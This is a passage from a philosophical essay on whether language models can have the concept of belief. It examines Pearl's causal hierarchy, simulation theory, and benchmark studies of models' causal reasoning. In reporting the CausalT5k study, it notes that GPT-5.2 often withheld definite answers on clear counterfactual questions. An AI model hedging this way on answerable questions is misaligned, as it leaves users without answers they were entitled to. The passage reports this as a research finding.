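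Tiehen cannot make the same reply if Heyes and Dickinson's standard for rats also applies to models. A system that could not understand causal relations would have no instrumental beliefs, so it would never act on an intention in their sense. Tiehen can therefore stay neutral about intentions only if a less demanding account of them remains possible. He seems to have a dispositional account in mind, since he says that models might have intentions on some dispositional accounts.

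### Simulation instead of theory

Tiehen sets aside simulation theory, the main rival to the theory-theory. According to simulation theory, people understand others by using their own minds as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what to do on that basis, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need to know how beliefs and goals lead to decisions in general, because she uses her own mind to get from one to the other. Such accounts are "information-poor" because, as *Folk Psychology* explains, they base our thinking about minds on capacities that involve no assumptions about how one mental state leads to another.

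This might suit a language model, which developers have trained to continue the writing of many different people. But imitating what someone would say is not necessarily simulating her. On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simulation must be a mental state, resemble the state it simulates, and come from reusing the kind of mechanism that produces such states. If Lisa sees a yellow banana, someone who uses his visual system to picture one is simulating her experience, unlike Rosanna, a "Super-Reasoner" who works out a similar image from her detailed knowledge of vision.

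A model could therefore simulate a chess player's belief only if it had a way of forming beliefs that it could reuse. It might need to have beliefs before it could understand them. Tiehen takes no stand on whether models have beliefs, so he can't rule this out by saying they have none. The encyclopedia does treat mechanisms as kinds of physical structure, which on a strict reading would prevent any silicon system from simulating a human being. But a functionalist has little reason to insist on that reading.

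It is less clear that simulation provides the *concept* of belief. Robert Gordon, a founder of simulation theory, held that we attribute a belief to someone by asserting something within a simulation of that person. Dokic replies in *Mental Simulation and the Reification of Beliefs* that imagining the world as Pierre sees it is not yet ascribing a belief to Pierre. The simulator also has to connect what she imagines with the world as she takes it to be. A child at play can say that she is holding a banana but that, in the game, it is a telephone. Similarly, someone can say, "It's raining, but according to Pierre, it's sunny." She is then using a psychological concept, but not the concept of a hidden state that explains behaviour.

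Dokic argues that this is still not enough. Anyone who has the concept of belief can understand that she herself might believe something false. Gordon thought that she could get this far by simulating Pierre simulating her. She would then think that it is raining, but that according to Pierre it is sunny and she merely believes it is raining. Dokic objects that this shows only that she understands that Pierre thinks she is wrong, not that she understands he might be right. She can also think that, according to Pierre, the square root of 4 is 3, without supposing that it could be. To understand that her own beliefs may be false, she has to think of beliefs as things in their own right, and Dokic thinks simulation needs help from a theory to make this possible.

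That only partly helps Tiehen, since the ability to think that one's beliefs may be false does not obviously involve any thought about causes. But he could point out that diaries can be wrong too. "According to Pierre's diary, it's sunny" has much the same form as "According to Pierre, it's sunny." One obvious difference is that Pierre's belief, unlike the diary entry, leads him to go out without an umbrella. Someone who knew only that beliefs and diary entries can be true or false would not understand most of what a belief is.

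A simulator might predict that Pierre will leave his umbrella at home. To have the full concept, she would also have to think that he left it *because* he believed it was sunny. If this "because" is causal, as Donald Davidson held, she needs to understand causation. If reasons explain actions without causing them, as Jonathan Dancy's view allows, she may not. So simulation theory does not refute Tiehen, but it makes his argument depend on a disputed view of how reasons explain actions. He suggests that readers who reject the theory-theory consider what would follow if it were true, but that gives them no reason to accept his conclusion about actual models.

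### Defining "cause", or learning it from use

In his paper on absences, Tiehen remarked that philosophers have offered functionalist theories of almost everything, including causation. If a role can also define "cause", a learner who lacked the word might pick it up the same way as "pain".

The philosopher Peter Menzies offered a definition of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that he started from platitudes about causation. One is that causation is an intrinsic relation, which depends only on the two events and what happens between them. Another is that it typically comes with *causal dependence*, which in the simplest case means that the second event would not have happened without the first. Menzies defined causation as the intrinsic relation that typically accompanies such dependence.

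The word "typically" lets Menzies count something as a cause even when the effect would have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's hadn't, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw. But her throw is related to the shattering in the way a throw normally is when nobody else is throwing, so Menzies can say that she caused it.

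Lewis was not persuaded. In an example of his reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would otherwise have shot down a bomber. The pilot helps to cause the bombing, but no chain of events need connect the two. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, also objected that causal relations are too varied. A boot moves a ball in one way and a low-carbohydrate dinner lowers blood sugar in quite another, so we need to know what makes all such relations causal. *What's wrong with canberra-planning causation?* replies that Menzies has already given the answer, which is that they all fill the same role.

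Even if Menzies is right, his definition won't help a model that lacks causal understanding. It replaces "cause" with claims about what *would* have happened, and Tiehen, following Pearl, holds that a model can't grasp such counterfactuals either.

We could try to define the counterfactual terms too. *Causation and the Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis account of theoretical terms* suggests that causal terms might define mental ones, counterfactual terms might define causal ones, and so on, with no single vocabulary defining all the others. But Raatikainen argues that unless we come to understand some words in another way, perhaps by observation or by having things pointed out to us, language may lose any connection with the world.

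Human beings must therefore get the idea of causation from something other than a chain of definitions. Perhaps we see it. Lewis describes watching a boot meet a football, which flies through the goalposts, and says he does not know whether he sees the causing or infers it. Even if he sees it, he has seen only one kind of causation, yet he can understand stories in which magic works by means unlike anything in our world. Or perhaps we get the idea from acting. Price and Menzies argued that our ordinary notions of cause and effect are essentially connected with our ability to intervene in the world. If so, a system that had only read text would lack the usual source of the concept, but one that could try things and see what happened might not.

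Everybody who understands the word "causes" learned its meaning, or was born knowing it, without first defining it in simpler terms. So the fact that the Ramsey sentence leaves the word undefined doesn't show that models can't learn what it means.

Perhaps models learn the concept of causation from the way people use causal words. A model that reads "The frost killed the tomatoes" may say that the tomatoes would probably have survived a warmer night. On one familiar view, understanding a word means being able to use it properly, and drawing this inference looks like proper use of "killed".

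Tiehen would say that the model has learned which words occur together, not how the things they refer to are related. He presents his argument as resting only on considerations about causation, so he shouldn't defend this reply with a general doubt that text can put a model in touch with the world. That doubt would count against the model's understanding of "rain" as much as its understanding of "cause". A better reply is that proper use of a word extends to unfamiliar cases. A competent speaker who learns that droughts lead to both prayers and rain can work out that extra prayers won't bring extra rain. If a model can do this across a wide range of new cases, it seems stubborn to insist that it doesn't understand the word "cause". If it can't, it hasn't mastered the word's use. On this view, appealing to the model's use of the word still requires settling whether models can reason about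 causes.

### Partial concepts

Most concepts can be grasped in part, but Tiehen writes as though a system either grasps what belief is or does not grasp it at all. Raatikainen doubts that every member of a community, or even most members, must know all the relevant platitudes. People blind from birth know a good deal about the colour red, such as that ripe tomatoes are red and that nothing can be red and green all over. They are missing something important, but it would be wrong to say that they have no concept of red.

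A system that doesn't understand causation might still know that beliefs can be false, that anyone who believes it is cold and wet believes it is wet, and that people usually look for things where they last saw them. This is roughly an associative theory of mind with a little logic added. It seems more accurate to credit such a system with part of the concept of belief than with none of it.

Tiehen's best reply is that the causal part of the concept of belief is too large for someone to lack it and still have the concept. All three clauses of the toy theory are causal, and Lewis required a state to fit *most* of the platitudes about the mind. But his requirement is about which states count as beliefs, not how many of the platitudes a person must know to have the concept. The case of colour suggests that a person may have the concept while being ignorant of quite a lot of the platitudes. It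 is also unclear how much of the concept someone needs in order to make assertions, especially if three-year-olds make them.

Causal understanding may also be patchy, like the practical rationality that Hurley finds in animals. A model might understand how beliefs lead to actions while understanding very little about causation in medicine, and it could then have a causal theory of mind. Examples of models making causal mistakes would not rule this out, since people make such mistakes too. To conclude that *no* language model can grasp belief, Tiehen needs a reason to think that models can't understand any causal relations, which is why he relies on Pearl's claim about what a system can learn in principle.

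## Whether causal knowledge can be learned from text

Pearl bases his claim on a mathematical result about what can be determined from observations. The result is sound, but it concerns records of events, such as when people prayed and when it rained. Language models learn from text, which also includes explanations of why it rained.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give medical examples of each:

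- **Association**, P(y | x): what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)): if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
- **Counterfactual**, P(yₓ | x′, y′): my headache has gone, but would it have gone without the aspirin?

All three kinds of question have answers in a *structural causal model*, which is a list of variables with a rule for each one. The rule determines the variable's value from other variables and from background factors that vary by chance. We run the rules unchanged to find out what we would observe. To find out what an intervention would do, we replace one variable's rule with a constant and keep the other rules the same.

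Suppose someone rolls two dice and tells us only their sum and their difference. If she reports a sum of 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is zero. But if she has decided to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is zero one time in six. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, but P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6, because changing the report doesn't change the dice.

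The technical-report version of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives an example in which mistaking a correlation for a causal effect would kill people. A quarter of an imaginary population has a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these people and harms everyone else. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with that symptom. As a result, 74 per cent of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent of the population would survive if doctors gave everyone the drug, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to nobody.

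In this model, about 2 per cent of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because we can't observe what would have happened to those same patients with the drug.

### Praying for rain

Tiehen takes his example of the praying church from the economists José-Antonio Espín-Sánchez, Salvador Gil-Guirado and Nicholas Ryan. According to Tiehen, they studied church records from Murcia for 1600 to 1836. The chance of rain on any given day was 71 per cent higher if the church had prayed for rain within the past month. The economists attributed this to drought, not to the prayers.

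The records alone could not establish this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the church prays in half of all months, and rain follows 60 per cent of the months with prayer and 20 per cent of those without.

One hypothesis is that prayer causes rain and nothing else connects the two. Rain is then equally likely whether the church prays of its own accord or on a bishop's orders, so P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.6.

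The other hypothesis is that drought causes both. Suppose there is a drought half the time. The church prays in 90 per cent of drought months and 10 per cent of other months. Rain follows 65 per cent of drought months and 15 per cent of other months, whether or not anyone prays. Then 90 per cent of prayers happen during a drought, and the records look like this:

P(rain | prayer) = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6

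P(rain | no prayer) = 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2

These are exactly the figures we started with. But if the bishop ordered prayers every month, only half of them would fall in a drought:

P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.4

The chance of rain would also be 0.4 if he banned prayer altogether. So both hypotheses fit the records equally well but differ on what the bishop can achieve. Another thousand years of records would not help us choose between them, and neither would knowing that the prayers came before the rain, since they do so on both hypotheses. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, in general, knowing the order of events in time is not enough to infer causes from observations.

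The bishop can still use the records to put limits on how likely rain would be if he ordered prayers. In the months when the church prayed anyway, an order to pray would have changed nothing. The church prayed and it rained in 30 per cent of all months, and the church prayed without rain in 20 per cent. P(rain | do(prayer)) must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever the causes are. The bishop can rule out that ordering prayers guarantees rain, but he can't tell whether it helps.

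### What the theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that the bishop's difficulty is almost universal. For almost any structural causal model, another model implies all the same associations but a different result for some intervention. One level up in the hierarchy, even a complete set of experimental results almost never determines every counterfactual.

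As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher. "Almost" means that the models for which this happens have measure zero. Such models exist, but a model picked at random from the space of all models would have zero probability of being one of them.

The theorem assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the true model beyond the data. Under these conditions, more data and computing power make no difference.

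With some causal knowledge, the bishop could use his records to work out how often rain would follow if he ordered prayers, without ordering any. Suppose he also has records of droughts, and knows that drought is the only thing that influences both prayer and rain and that prayer doesn't affect drought. He can then take how often rain follows prayer in drought months and in other months, weight the two figures by how common such months are, and get an answer of 40 per cent. If he lacks that knowledge, his records fit equally well with the theory that prayers cause droughts, which then end in rain. On that theory, rain would follow ordered prayers 60 per cent of the time.

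Tiehen sums this up with a slogan from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "No causes in, no causes out". He takes it to mean that a system must start with *unlearned* causal assumptions, but this goes beyond the theorem. The theorem implies that the bishop can't get his assumptions from the same records. He might have been born with them, but he might also have learned them from an experiment, or from someone who had done one.

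The theorem is also only about what the data settle, so a learner might still guess correctly when they don't settle the answer. Scientists' data rarely rule out every theory but one, yet scientists often choose well because they find some theories more plausible from the start. Tiehen mentions attempts to build causal assumptions into neural networks but says that standard models have none, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

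### Text that contains claims about causes

Suppose a language model never sees the church records but reads the economists' paper, which explains that droughts led to the prayers. The theorem is about learners that observe only whether the church prayed and whether it rained, so it does not cover a model that reads a causal explanation. This is true even though the model has run no experiment and so, in one sense, has only observed.

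Pearl made much the same point. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) interviewed him about ChatGPT and GPT-4, five years after they had co-written a popular book on causation. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not taken into account that the training text might itself contain causal information. When Mackenzie asked whether AI programs were still on the ladder's first rung, Pearl answered that its restrictions "do not hold anymore".

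Pearl had tried ChatGPT on an example from the book, in which a captain signals to a firing squad, two soldiers shoot, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT's first responses included irrelevant points, such as that it is dangerous to shoot people. After some prompting, its answer was that the second soldier would have killed the prisoner anyway, which Pearl graded A+.

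He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. In his view, it had no structure into which it could fit new knowledge. Someone who asked about a problem with the same causal structure, but about inoculations, would have to guide it to the answer from scratch.

Tiehen cites this interview as the place where Pearl extends his claim to language models. The interview supports the claim that ChatGPT had no causal model in 2023. But Tiehen says that Pearl's view rests on what a system can learn in principle, and in the interview Pearl no longer applies that argument to text. His remaining claim is a prediction that ChatGPT won't apply what it has learned to new problems. This can be tested, but a failure in one chatbot would not show that every language model must fail.

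Other writers still apply the original argument to language models. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and this includes almost all current language models. On this view, when they seem to reason about causes, they must be relying on regularities in their training data. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) claims, more cautiously, that a system that can only model statistical associations cannot reliably answer questions about interventions.

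I think the cautious claim is right, but it leaves open whether a language model is such a system. A model learns associations between words, but it may still be able to represent more than associations between the things those words are about. A student who learns chemistry entirely from lectures hears only a sequence of sounds, yet she may still learn what acid does to limestone.

The levels do coincide in one case, when the language model is itself the causal system being studied. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) takes this approach and analyzes how a model's output depends on its prompt. Nothing inside the model influences the prompt, so observing a prompt and setting it give the same probabilities for the reply. This is useful to people who study language models, but it has no bearing on whether a model knows anything about rain.

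### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, agree that text offers a "loop hole" in the theorem, but they don't think that models which exploit it understand causes. Their example is that it gets colder as you go up a mountain. You could learn this by collecting pairs of altitudes and temperatures and working out which influences which, or by reading it on Wikipedia.

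Zečević and colleagues explain the second route by allowing the variables in a causal model to be causal facts. One variable might be whether altitude affects temperature, and another might be what people write about it in encyclopaedias. The fact influences the articles, so questions about altitude and temperature tend to appear near the right answers. A language model can learn this correlation as it would any other. They conjecture that whenever a model gets a causal question right, it is repeating a causal fact that somebody else discovered in this way. It would repeat a falsehood just as readily if the text contained one.

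This is a plausible account of where the information comes from, but a weaker argument that models don't understand what they have learned. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from physical measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that reading an article is not. But almost everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer learned it by being told. Zečević and colleagues also count a model as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right causal fact, wherever the fact came from, so a model that only repeats what it has read can meet their definition.

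*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), in which a language model chooses experiments, draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar facts. It argues that scientific writing is largely about what causes what, and that its patterns follow the real causes because the writers understand them. A model that learns these patterns therefore learns reasonable expectations about causes, even though it has never done an experiment.

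The stronger objection to a model that only parrots text is that it can't say anything new, so it should fail when nobody has written down the answer. For example, we could invent a valley where droughts make the villagers ring bells and also tend to end in rain, then ask whether more bell-ringing would bring more rain. A model with a general grasp of common causes should say no. Pearl had much the same test in mind when he mentioned inoculations, and researchers have built benchmarks around such questions.

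### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A reader might also learn from text how to discover causes for herself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist from a textbook about past experiments and then carry out successful experiments of its own.

They first argue that nothing in principle rules out learning causal knowledge from text. In their example, an expert works with many systems, each with a fixed number of variables and no causal loops. For each system, the expert changes every variable in turn, observes the others, and then uses the findings to achieve some goal. The learner sees only the record. It can copy the routine of changing each variable and observing the others, and if it does this on a new system, it will discover what causes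 what there. It then has all the information it needs to reach its goal, so the only question is whether it has learned how to use that information.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a neural network would in fact learn this by training one to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E. The causal links changed between episodes. In each episode, the network had five steps for experiments and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D.

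The network came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the expert's better than four simpler strategies did. Two of these strategies relied on correlations, and two on crude readings of the experiments, such as repeating whichever action had been followed by the highest value. However, the network had to intervene during the test rather than only watch.

Another experiment had ten variables and a cue that marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen. In a more complicated setting, explanations in ordinary language helped networks generalize correctly from training data in which the possible causes always occurred together. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After a prompt containing a few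 examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the same strategy to new cases.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because although the learner is passive, the records it learns from describe an expert's interventions and so contain more than associations. Records of ordinary churchgoers would not have been enough. But text is full of reports of people changing something to see what happens, from drug trials to complaints that a cake sank when the cook left out the eggs. A system that learned from such reports might know to settle the question about Murcia by tossing a coin each month to decide whether the church should pray. On my figures, if prayer works, rain would follow 60 per cent of months with prayer and 20 per cent of months without. If it doesn't, rain would follow 40 per cent of both.

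Knowing how to do the experiment is different from knowing the result. A chatbot without tools can't do the experiment itself, so it can only suggest the coin toss to someone in Murcia.

### Difference-makers among words

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch thinks that ordinary next-word prediction already uncovers causal structure. In *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), he compares it to the *method of difference*, which people use, for example, to find out which switch works which light. If a light comes on when they flip one switch and leave the rest alone, that switch makes a difference to the light.

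Varied text allows something similar with words. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The German translation of the English word 'dog' is 'Hund'". A second sentence replaces "word" with "token" and still ends in "Hund". A third replaces "German" with "French" and ends in "chien", and a fourth replaces "dog" with "cat" and ends in "Katze".

To predict the last word correctly every time, a model must change its prediction when "German" becomes "French" or "dog" becomes "cat", but not when "word" becomes "token". A model that gets this wrong makes more errors, and training adjusts its weights to reduce them.

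Pietsch applies the same reasoning to false causes. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and people in raincoats coincide with wet streets 95 per cent of the time. A model that predicts wet streets from rain alone is never wrong. One that gives any weight to raincoats will sometimes make mistakes, so training should teach a model to ignore raincoats.

This works only if the text mentions the rain. If it doesn't, raincoats are an excellent clue, and training will teach the model to rely on them. The church records have this problem when they omit the droughts. Prediction also works just as well from effect to cause. A model trained to predict the weather from the state of the street will learn that wet streets are a good sign of rain, even though wetting a street doesn't cause rain.

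To deal with such cases, Pietsch requires that the examples vary enough and that those we compare not differ in any other way that matters. He says the structure a model finds in text will match the world *if* the training text is adequately chosen. But to know that a collection of text meets these conditions, we would have to know a lot about what influences what. So his argument explains well how a model learns which words matter to which other words, but it doesn't answer the objection "no causes in, no causes out". A simpler answer is that text already states causes, as when somebody writes that the street is wet *because* it rained.

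### Whether training extracts the information

A model might fail to learn about causes even if the text contains the information. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) consider the task of reading a list of correlations and judging a claim about what causes what. They prove a limit on three common ways of adapting a model to this task: training it on correct answers, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and putting examples in its prompt.

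They treat the model as scoring each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If two cases have almost the same features, their scores must be almost the same too:

difference in score ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the two cases look to the model, κ limits the size of the features, and B limits the size of the weights. If B × κ is 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. With more variables, the descriptions get longer and the crucial difference takes up a smaller share of the words, so it is harder for the model to separate right answers from wrong ones.

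The proof covers only lazy training, in which a model's features hardly change, and not the original training on text, which creates those features. It therefore gives a reason to doubt that a little extra training will teach a model to infer causes from long lists of correlations, but not to doubt that models can learn about causes at all.

Roy and Parbhoo's own solution assumes that language models can learn causal knowledge from text. They leave the language model unchanged and ask it narrow questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A to a new value. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each possible set of causal links. They prove that this program will find the right set if the model answers more than half of the questions about interventions correctly, which Tiehen could hardly accept as an assumption.

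In puzzles where the variables are just letters and nobody intervenes on anything, a model has to work out its answers from a list of correlations. A chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C, imply the same pattern of correlations, so clever questioning can't reveal which is correct. Such questioning may help a model use the information it has, but it can't replace an experiment.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied what happens when a model has both correlations and the results of interventions. Xun trained small networks on numbers from artificial worlds whose causes were known. In each of 50 test worlds, two variables had a negative correlation although increasing the first would increase the second. When the prompt contained only observations, the networks did not get better at telling the direction of the effect as Xun increased the share of interventional data in their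 training. What mattered more was the kind of evidence in the prompt:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Wrong direction | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 29 | 14 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 4 | 5 |

The first row is not very surprising, since the observations did not settle the answer. The second is more worrying, because the network had evidence from interventions and still tended to follow the correlation. When Xun deleted the observations from this network's prompts, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, so it was able to use the other evidence. The good results may somewhat overstate the networks' ability, because every true effect was positive and training had also taught them to expect positive effects. Still, the pattern suggests that a language model that has read that prayer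 doesn't bring rain could be misled by a prompt with many examples of rain following prayer. A network with nearly a billion parameters showed a similar tendency, but Xun did not test models trained on ordinary text.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) also offers some encouraging evidence about the third rung. It finds that language models can work out counterfactuals from examples in a prompt in a controlled setting. Suppose y is always twice x plus some luck, and in one case x was 3 and y was 7. The luck was 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. The model has to infer the rule from other cases, work out the luck in this one, and keep it fixed while changing x. Networks did this better with more varied training data and more layers. But the set-up stipulates that x causes y, so the experiments test reasoning with a known cause, not discovering one.

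### Learning by acting

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from the theorem in another way, because the learner acts and observes the results. Bareinboim and colleagues list it as the typical form of machine learning on the second rung. When Mackenzie asked whether it allows a machine to understand that rung, Pearl said yes but put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many chess games may know that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In his view, it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or predict the result of combining two actions it has tried only separately.

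Language models trained this way, often with access to tools, can also act and observe the results. A model that changes a line of code and runs the program again has intervened on the program. So such models no longer learn only from data they passively receive.

How much this helps depends on what the models can change. Editing computer programs will not teach a model what causes rain. But software is an unusually good place to learn about counterfactuals, because a model can often restart a program from the same state, change one line, and see what would have happened. A doctor cannot return a dead patient to an earlier state to see whether a drug would have saved him.

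The limits Pearl places on reinforcement learning may also be less severe for a system that has learned how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues found that their network could exploit a causal link from D to E that was absent from its training, because it tested the link when it needed to. Predicting the effect of combined actions is harder, since it is not always the sum of their separate effects. Pearl says that predicting the combined effect requires a causal model. If he is right, a language model that could reliably make such predictions about unfamiliar systems would have a causal model.

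## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

A fair test of causal reasoning has to rule out three shortcuts. If a model correctly answers that extra prayers would not bring Murcia extra rain, it may be repeating the economists' paper. It may have learned that questions worded this way usually have the answer "no". Or the prompt may have stated that prayer does not affect rain, so the model only had to apply that rule.

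Researchers can prevent recall by inventing the subject matter. *Think Fast* (2026) includes a puzzle in which Dextranol becomes active when Rexvultane is toxic, unless another nutrient blocks the effect. The model has to find which one starting condition to change so that a target reaches the desired state. Because the prompt contains every rule, a good score would show that a model can trace the consequences of an intervention when it is given the mechanisms, but not that it can discover the mechanisms itself.

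The prompt can also describe a situation without stating any rule for what counts as a cause. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) puts into words 25 diagrams taken or adapted from the philosophical literature on causation. In one, C leads to D, which leads to E. A would also lead to E, through B, but C blocks that route. If A and C both happen, the intuitive answer is that C causes E, by way of D, although A would have produced E without C, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's.

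GPT-4 answered this correctly and got 13 of the 25 right, while GPT-3.5 got one. Among models from early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave 14 correct and 9 partly correct answers, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 10 correct and 15 partly correct. OpenAI's o3-mini gave only 2 correct and 11 partly correct, perhaps because the prompt now asked for short answers. The test is small, and philosophers have discussed many of the diagrams in print. Some of GPT-4's errors were quite crude. In one case it worked out that F, which would have prevented E, did not happen, and concluded from this that E did not happen.

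### Clues in the wording

The best-known benchmark, CLadder, dates from 2023. Its yes-or-no questions cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. A program generates them from structural causal models, so researchers can always produce new ones. Scores have risen from 56 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 95 per cent for GPT-5.5 when it reasons before answering.

Rapid improvement on these tests may not reflect progress in causal reasoning, because Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that many answers can be guessed from cues in the questions. Many questions about the effect of a treatment begin with two probabilities, and comparing them nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the rest of the question contains. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question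 and the presence of the word "increase", and it scored 87 per cent. When they deleted the description of what causes what from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to work out the answer, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points.

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data online. Their experiments show that the patterns exist, but not that the models rely on them. A model that can solve the full problem properly may still guess well when half of it is missing. One group of questions also fits their explanation badly. In the questions about collider bias (a misleading correlation caused by looking only at selected cases), the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". Models that had learned CLadder's patterns should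 have learned this one, because it is the easiest. The random forest got all of these questions right, but GPT-5.2 got 59 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 70 per cent, even with reasoning.

Another of their results is harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost always got it wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". Someone who was reasoning about causes would have given the same answer both times.

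The models also scored close to 50 per cent on CounterBench, a separate set of yes-or-no questions about counterfactuals, while the random forest scored 79 per cent. The prompt asked the models for one-word answers, which may have lowered their scores, although those with reasoning switched on did no better.

Because of such clues, Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the question generator private or comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same data. A score of 95 per cent is much weaker evidence of causal reasoning if a program that only counts words and compares numbers can score 87 per cent.

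### Three questions about one passage

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested reading comprehension with 4,145 passages and three multiple-choice questions about each. In one passage, a clot blocks an artery and starves a patient's heart of blood. The blockage goes untreated for four hours while heart muscle gradually dies. The passage also describes a standard procedure for reopening blocked vessels. The questions are:

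- **Discovery:** What caused the shortage of blood to the heart? (The clot.)
- **Intervention:** What is the expected outcome if doctors perform the procedure? (Blood flows again.)
- **Counterfactual:** Would less muscle have died if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening? (Yes.)

The discovery question asks for a cause that the passage states, so it doesn't quite fit on Pearl's first rung, which is about association. An example of a first-rung question is "How likely is a blocked artery, given the patient's heart trace?"

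The percentages below are for models that saw no worked examples. Guessing would score 20 per cent, since each question had five options.

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (a small model) | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

Even the small model could usually find a stated cause, but larger models did far better on the other two questions. People did well on all three, so the models' errors on counterfactuals don't come only from confusing questions.

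The size of the gap is less certain. To keep models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model all classified as causally unrelated without seeing the passage. This was sensible, but it also selected causal links that these models did not predict, and GPT-5 was then tested on them.

Many errors were also not about causation. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to counterfactual questions contained claims that the passage did not support. In the heart example, a model's answer might be that the procedure restores blood flow and halves mortality. The passage doesn't mention mortality, so the answer is wrong, but it doesn't suggest that the model misunderstands what the procedure does. Another quarter of the errors contradicted the passage or the question's premise, which is harder to excuse.

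Later models have faced more open-ended questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 per cent. Half of the score is the share of causal steps in an answer that GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found clearly stated, and the other half is GPT-5.4's rating of how well the answer covered a list of requirements. GPT-5.5's score therefore does not mean that it got a third of the answers wrong. An essay by a good historian might also lose marks for leaving obvious steps unstated. The result is better evidence that models' explanations have gaps than that their counterfactual reasoning is an illusion.

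Newer models do not always do better. In *CausalT5k* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 59.5 per cent of a set of counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 often identified a counterfactual claim as delicate and then gave no definite answer, even when the case was clear. Such hedging explains only part of the difference, since it made up 15 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers and 12 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's.

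A model may also have memorized the answer to a question but be unable to say what would follow if the question changed. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking a question, changing it, and then undoing the change. Suppose Ann has three boxes of four pencils and then loses a box. A model that answers 12, then 8, then 12 again once she finds the box is consistent. So is one that answers 13, 9 and 13, even though its multiplication is wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, most of the small open models tested were right more often than they were consistent, which suggests that some of the right answers came from memory. Consistency is weak evidence of understanding, though, because a model can see its first answer and copy it when the change is undone.

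### The same errors in people

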